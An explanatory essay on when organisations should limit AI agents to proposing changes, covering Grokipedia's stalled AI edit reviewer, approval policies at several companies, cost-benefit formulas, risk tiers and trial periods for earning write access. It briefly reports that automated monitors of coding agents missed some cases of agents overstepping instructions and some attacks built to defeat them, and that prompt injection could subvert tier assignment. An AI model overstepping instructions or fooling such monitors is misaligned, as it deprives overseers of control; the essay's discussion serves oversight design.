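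These approval rates don't measure Grok's catch rate, and nobody seems to have checked a large sample of its decisions against sources. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) offers indirect evidence about the articles. Four language models, including Grok, rated the neutrality of both sites' articles about members of governments, and rated more of Grokipedia's as biased. Grok itself rated some Grokipedia articles as biased. A model can apparently find faults in its own published text when asked about them specifically, although no person confirmed that these faults were real.

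*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) covers 225,496 suggestions from 34,519 pages and reports no decisions by Grok after 24 April. Until then, Grok had approved 76.5% of factual corrections, and in the site's first months it typically took about three minutes to decide. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including one to record that SpaceX had sold shares to the public. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed.

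The site's log had also become unreliable, so any approval rate calculated from it would be wrong. After a mass rewrite of the articles in March, the log began to list many accepted suggestions as rejected, apparently because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. On the article about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits were now listed as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

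CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) ("Grokipedia, silent for months, has woken up again") reports that Grok began processing suggestions again in late September. For about five months, people had been sending corrections to a reviewer that wasn't working. If the personnel manager stopped answering, colleagues would probably ask why within a week. A company that gives the job to an AI should have software alert a person when proposals wait too long, and should store every decision in a log that the reviewer can't rewrite.

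## When should an agent be limited to proposing?

An organisation should limit an agent to proposing changes when reviewing them before they take effect prevents enough harm to justify the effort. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how much damage an error does before somebody undoes it. Organisations follow four different policies, mostly because they estimate these quantities differently.

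### Four policies

One policy is to require human approval for every write. GitLab's defaults let agents read freely but require a person's approval before every change or deletion. Amazon adopted a similar rule in March 2026, after a run of outages on its retail site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. One outage lasted six hours and blocked checkout for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code didn't cause it.

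This policy is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which changes are safe. It also makes a named person answerable for each change, which some people value regardless of the error rate. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, requires final responsibility to rest with a person or a recorded override, however accurate the software becomes. The paper drops an earlier argument that irreversible mistakes rule out automation at any error rate. Even a deletion does finite harm, which depends on backups and compensation, so a low enough error rate could justify automation.

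A team at OpenAI takes the opposite approach and lets agents merge changes first and fix them later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product. The team, which started with only three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and agents do most of the reviewing. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the policy would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. The agents also copied weak patterns already in the code, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up until they automated the cleanup.

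A third group sorts changes by risk. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that sending everything to a reviewer leads to rubber-stamping, while sending nothing leaves the agent unchecked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, says people cannot approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with government agencies from four other countries, presents agents as a way to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the document's advice to require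 human approval where "the cost of error is high", as with deleting critical records.

Some evidence from IT departments weighs against treating every change alike. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that companies that sent all changes to an advisory board, regardless of risk, had no better availability or failure rates than others. Companies that managed changes effectively did have better availability. These correlations don't show that sorting changes by risk improves availability.

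Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI let automatic checks decide on most of their coding agents' riskier actions. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people refused. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent judges any request by the coding agent to act outside a restricted area of the computer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed such a judgement. The second agent approved 713 and denied 7. Only 3 of the denials ended with a question to the user, who would have had to review all 720 requests under manual approval.

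The case for this policy is that frequent interruptions slow work down and lead people to turn the checks off. But automatic checks miss things. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it. Anthropic's classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, built to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Both systems also judge actions rather than finished changes.

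### What the disagreement is about

Amazon's retail engineers and Lopopolo's team both use AI to write software, but they reached opposite conclusions about review. The difference makes sense because an error could do more harm at Amazon, where a bad change can stop millions of people from buying anything. Lopopolo's product had hundreds of internal users, and an agent could often repair a fault quickly.

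People who want every write approved expect reviewers to catch many errors that would otherwise do serious harm. Those who prefer to fix errors later think that errors are easy to undo and that waiting for approval does more harm. Supporters of automatic checks doubt that tired reviewers catch many errors. Sorting changes by risk makes it possible to use each approach where its assumptions hold, provided someone sorts the changes correctly.

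Better measurements wouldn't settle the argument about responsibility. A company may want a named person to approve each dismissal letter even if an agent makes fewer mistakes than the company's managers. The rest of the disagreement is about quantities that a company can estimate.

### A rule for a single change

Let *p* be the chance that a change is bad, *c* the catch rate, and *L* the loss if a bad change goes live. Reviewing the change before it takes effect prevents an average loss of *pcL*. It is worthwhile when

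*pcL* > *k* + *d* + (1 − *p*)*fG*,

where *k* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *d* is the cost of delay, *f* is the share of good changes that reviewers wrongly reject, and *G* is the value lost with each of those.

Suppose an agent updates prices in an online shop. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each wrong price costs the shop $5,000 on average. Reviewing a change costs $10 in the reviewer's time and $3 in delay. Reviewers also reject 5% of good changes at a cost of $40 each, which adds about $2 per change. The total cost of review is therefore about $15 per change.

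If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, each review prevents an average loss of $80 and leaves the shop $65 better off. If they catch 13.6%, each review prevents an average loss of $13.60 and leaves the shop $1.40 worse off. The break-even catch rate is 15%. If reviewers approve everything unread, they prevent no losses and the shop still pays for the delay. All of these figures are invented except the 13.6%, which comes from Anthropic's test of permission prompts and may be a poor guide to how well people check prices.

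Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If *q* is the chance that a reading is correct and *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, review pays when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*.

If reviewers add no errors, this gives the same answer as comparing *pcL* with *k*, since *p* = 1 − *q* and *r* = *p*(1 − *c*). Lonkar's version has the advantage that *r* can also include errors that reviewers introduce, such as changing a correct figure to a wrong one.

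Those errors can outweigh the benefit. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulates an environmental AI system that passes some cases to a reviewer. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. When a missed case caused a small loss, review slightly increased the total loss, counting the review itself. When a missed case caused 20 times as much loss, review cut the total by 78%.

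Near the break-even point, small differences in skill can change whether an agent should be limited to proposing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it unchecked. In the model, a slight improvement in the worker or the AI can make the best choice jump from one option to another. The price-checking shop would therefore learn more from planting a few errors to see how many its reviewers catch than from debating whether the reviewers are "good enough".

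A change that passes this test may still not get a place in the queue, because reviewers' time is limited. The shop should start with the changes that save the most per minute of checking. Lonkar includes a limit on reviewers' time in the rule for this reason. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk, and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds that maximum.

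### What makes an error cheap or expensive

The loss *L* depends heavily on how long an error stays live. If the wrong price costs the shop $200 an hour and nobody notices for 25 hours, the loss is $5,000. If the shop installs an alarm for unusual sales and staff can restore the old price within an hour, the loss falls to $200. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors then prevents an average loss of only $3.20 per change. Each review costs $15, so the agent should write directly.

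Now suppose the agent and reviewer stay the same, but three partner sites copy the shop's prices every few minutes, and correcting each site costs $500. Restoring the shop's own page is no longer enough, and the loss rises to $1,700. Review now prevents an average loss of $27.20, so the agent should go back to proposing changes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how errors spread when unreviewed changes build on one another. Let *a* be the share of changes that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one such change taken alone, and *β* how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed changes. The average cost per change is then

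(1 − *a*)*k* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread (*β* = 0) and the harm is less than the cost of review, the cheapest choice is to review nothing. If *β* is 1.5 and the harm is 30% of the cost of review, the cheapest choice is to review 22% of changes. This share rises to 92% if the harm is 80% of the cost of review. The model assumes that reviewers catch everything and that all changes are alike. In practice, a company should check the changes that other pages and programs are most likely to copy.

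Who approves a change doesn't affect how easily an organisation can undo it. A payment, for example, is no easier to recover because a manager signed it off. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice.

Using the average loss from all errors can also make review look too valuable. The errors reviewers catch are often ones somebody would soon have noticed anyway, such as a price of $0, while a price that is wrong by 4% could get past the reviewer and stay up for months. The rule should use the average loss from the errors reviewers would catch.

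### The rule applied to common changes

The table applies the rule to seven changes. All the figures are invented, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

| Change | Chance it is bad | Catch rate | Loss if live | Loss prevented by review | Cost of review and delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo on a wiki page | 1% | 80% | $2 | $0.02 | $1 | Write directly |
| Wiki claim about a living person | 5% | 50% | $20,000 | $500 | $20 | Propose |
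| Code with good tests and quick rollback | 1% | 40% | $1,000 | $4 | $40 | Write after tests pass |
| Code with neither | 10% | 40% | $5,000 | $200 | $40 | Propose |
| Ledger entry, with payment approved separately | 2% | 60% | $50 | $0.60 | $5 | Write directly |
| Ledger entry that triggers a payment | 2% | 60% | $4,000 | $48 | $8 | Propose |
| Belief document about a supplier | 10% | 30% | $10,000 | $300 | $60 | Propose |

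A bad typo correction does little harm, and almost any reader can undo it. Software should still check that the edit doesn't change names, numbers or quotations, since the agent might "correct" an unusual surname.

For the claim about a living person, most of the loss falls on somebody outside the organisation, who had no say in whether the agent could publish. The estimate of *L* should include that person's loss, even if they would never sue. With these figures, proposing remains the better choice as long as reviewers catch at least 2% of the errors, so a rough estimate of the catch rate is enough to decide.

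Good tests reduce both the chance that a code change is bad and the value of reviewing it, because people often miss the same defects that tests can't reveal. Quick rollback matters just as much because it limits the loss from a bad change. If that loss would exceed $10,000, a person should review the code even after it passes its tests. A bad change to a customer database can easily cause a larger loss, since restoring the old code doesn't restore deleted records.

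A ledger entry is easy to reverse while the money is still in the account, so the agent can add entries directly if a person later approves each payment with the invoice in view. Lonkar likewise leaves the release of payments to a company's existing two-person controls. If the entry itself triggers the payment, any error has to be caught before the agent writes the entry. An entry that only records a completed payment is also low-risk, because the bookkeeper can compare it with the bank statement.

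The belief document has the lowest catch rate in the table because reviewers have little to check it against. The agent should still only propose changes to it, since buyers and other documents rely on it. But the company should apply the rule to the total change since the last full review. If it applied the rule to each edit separately, a series of small increases in a supplier's bankruptcy risk would get through, because each has an *L* close to zero.

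### From single changes to risk tiers

A company can estimate the three quantities once for each kind of change and group similar kinds into tiers, since nobody can estimate them for every edit.

AWS uses tiers of review for changes to agents themselves. Minor edits to the wording of an agent's instructions need only automatic checks, as long as they can't materially alter its behaviour. AWS's baseline for an agent's own actions is stricter. Agents may read without approval, but even a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Without exceptions, an organisation following this baseline would have to approve every write. AWS also allows standing permissions, which let an agent repeat a routine operation after a reviewer has approved it once.

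*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, sets its agent's write permissions by location. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could give itself more permissions by changing its own settings there. The user also confirms every computation before the agent submits it.

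*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five kinds of action that should always require the owner's approval: external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. According to the paper, the right number of prompts is an open problem, because people approve mechanically when there are too many, and with too few, a prompt may come after the damage is done. The Singapore Consensus describes Singapore's framework for AI agents, which also requires approval for unusual behaviour. This is useful because a change can be dangerous even when changes of that kind are normally safe. For example, an agent that usually corrects three spellings a day has probably gone wrong if it suddenly submits 4,000 corrections.

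The tiers only work if the agent can't choose its own tier. AWS recommends using fixed rules to assign tiers, because a language model assigning them would be open to prompt injection. For the shop, a rule might let the agent change a price by up to 5% and send larger changes to a person.

### Earning direct write access

An agent can move to a less restrictive tier by building up a record of correct changes. If it makes *n* changes without an error, the highest error rate *e* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

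(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

An agent that gets at least 1% of its changes wrong has at most a 5% chance of making 299 in a row without a mistake. A run of 299 correct changes is therefore enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%, provided that somebody checked the changes properly and future work is similar.

An agent could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 25.9% after ten clean changes, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026). Taneja and Weber, who work for Pheo, a maker of software that allows or blocks agents' commands, propose longer trials for riskier kinds of action. In their system, a single rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent may need far more approvals than the minimum. The last column of the table shows the average number of approvals needed if the agent's true error rate is exactly at the limit.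 The row for 1% uses the same formulas.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean changes needed in a row | Average number of approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,919 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

A much better agent, with a true error rate of 0.1%, would need only about 350 approvals on average to reach 299 in a row.

The acceptable error rate can be calculated from the decision rule. If *K* is the total cost of reviewing a change, direct writing is better when *p* is below *K*/(*cL*). With the shop's original figures and a catch rate of 80%, that threshold is 0.375%, and it takes about 800 changes without an error to establish that the agent is below it. If an error cost only $50, the threshold would be 37.5%, and seven changes without an error would be enough.

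At the other extreme, Taneja and Weber never let an agent earn the right to perform 13 of their 33 kinds of action, including deleting data and changing access rights, because these actions can't be undone, however good the agent's record is. *We Fixed the Scorer First* is right that the loss from an error is still finite, but this makes little practical difference. If an error would cost $10 million and a review still cost $15, the agent would need about 1.6 million clean changes to earn that right.

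These calculations assume that every change counted as clean was correct. If reviewers catch only 40% of errors during the trial, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5% after 300 approvals in a row, and at a catch rate of 13.6% it could be over 7%. Ordinary approvals are therefore poor evidence that the agent is accurate. During a trial, somebody should compare each change with its source, and the company should plant errors to measure how many the checkers miss.

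The changes also have to be reasonably independent. If 300 handbook edits all replace the same old telephone number, they amount to little more than one test. Lonkar gives the example of invoices from a single supplier, which share a layout and so tend to produce the same mistakes. A trial should include the awkward cases that the agent will meet later, such as memos that apply to only one office.

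Even an agent that passes a trial will make mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, an agent that edits 200 pages a night gets two wrong on average. If a company runs trials for many kinds of change, some agents will also pass by luck. Taneja and Weber calculate that with 100 separate trials at 95% confidence, about five could end in the wrong decision.

The permission should cover only what the trial tested. AWS advises limiting a standing permission to a specific command, resource or form of request, and refusing permissions that cover a whole type of operation without limits. A shop that has tested small price changes on clothing has learned little about how the agent would price electronics.

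Lonkar suggests introducing such permissions in stages. The system first runs without affecting anything, then with a person checking its output, then alone on a few low-risk items, and only later more widely. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a working company. It also takes time, since 300 careful checks at ten minutes each take 50 hours. That may be reasonable for a type of change the agent makes every day, but if the agent makes the change only twice a month, it would need more than twelve years to reach 300, so a person might as well keep approving it.

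### Keeping and losing the permission

After the trial, the company should keep checking a random sample of the agent's changes. Suppose somebody carefully checks 60 a month. If the agent's error rate has risen to 5%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. But if the rate is still 1%, the chance is 45%, so withdrawing permission after a single error would often restrict agents that are performing as well as expected.

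Suspending the permission only after two errors in the same month reduces that problem. The 1% agent would lose its permission in about 12% of months, and the 5% agent in about 81%. A company can choose a stricter or looser limit depending on how much harm an error would do. A single serious error, such as a false accusation against a named person, should be enough to suspend the permission immediately.

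If a sample in June reveals a new kind of mistake, the company should also search for it in everything the agent has written since the last clean sample. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that people have the authority to stop an agent and roll back its actions. It also suggests leaving some decisions to people permanently, so that they keep the skills to check the agent's work.

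Warning signs can justify checking a larger sample before anyone finds an error. Lonkar's examples include unfamiliar document layouts and a rise in cases the system doesn't support. These signs show that the work has changed, but someone has to check the results to learn whether the agent has got worse at it.

A new model should have its own trial, because the old record is for a different program. Lonkar applies this to any change in the model, its instructions, the checking rules or the way documents are prepared, since each can affect the result. If the supplier still offers the old version, the company can keep using it until the new one has passed.

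The fresh trial can reuse the 300 changes from the first trial, because people have already established the right answers for them. The company can give the new model the same tasks and have people examine only the answers that differ. It should also add recent cases and planted errors, because the old tasks may no longer resemble the agent's current work. The new model should only propose changes until it passes the trial.
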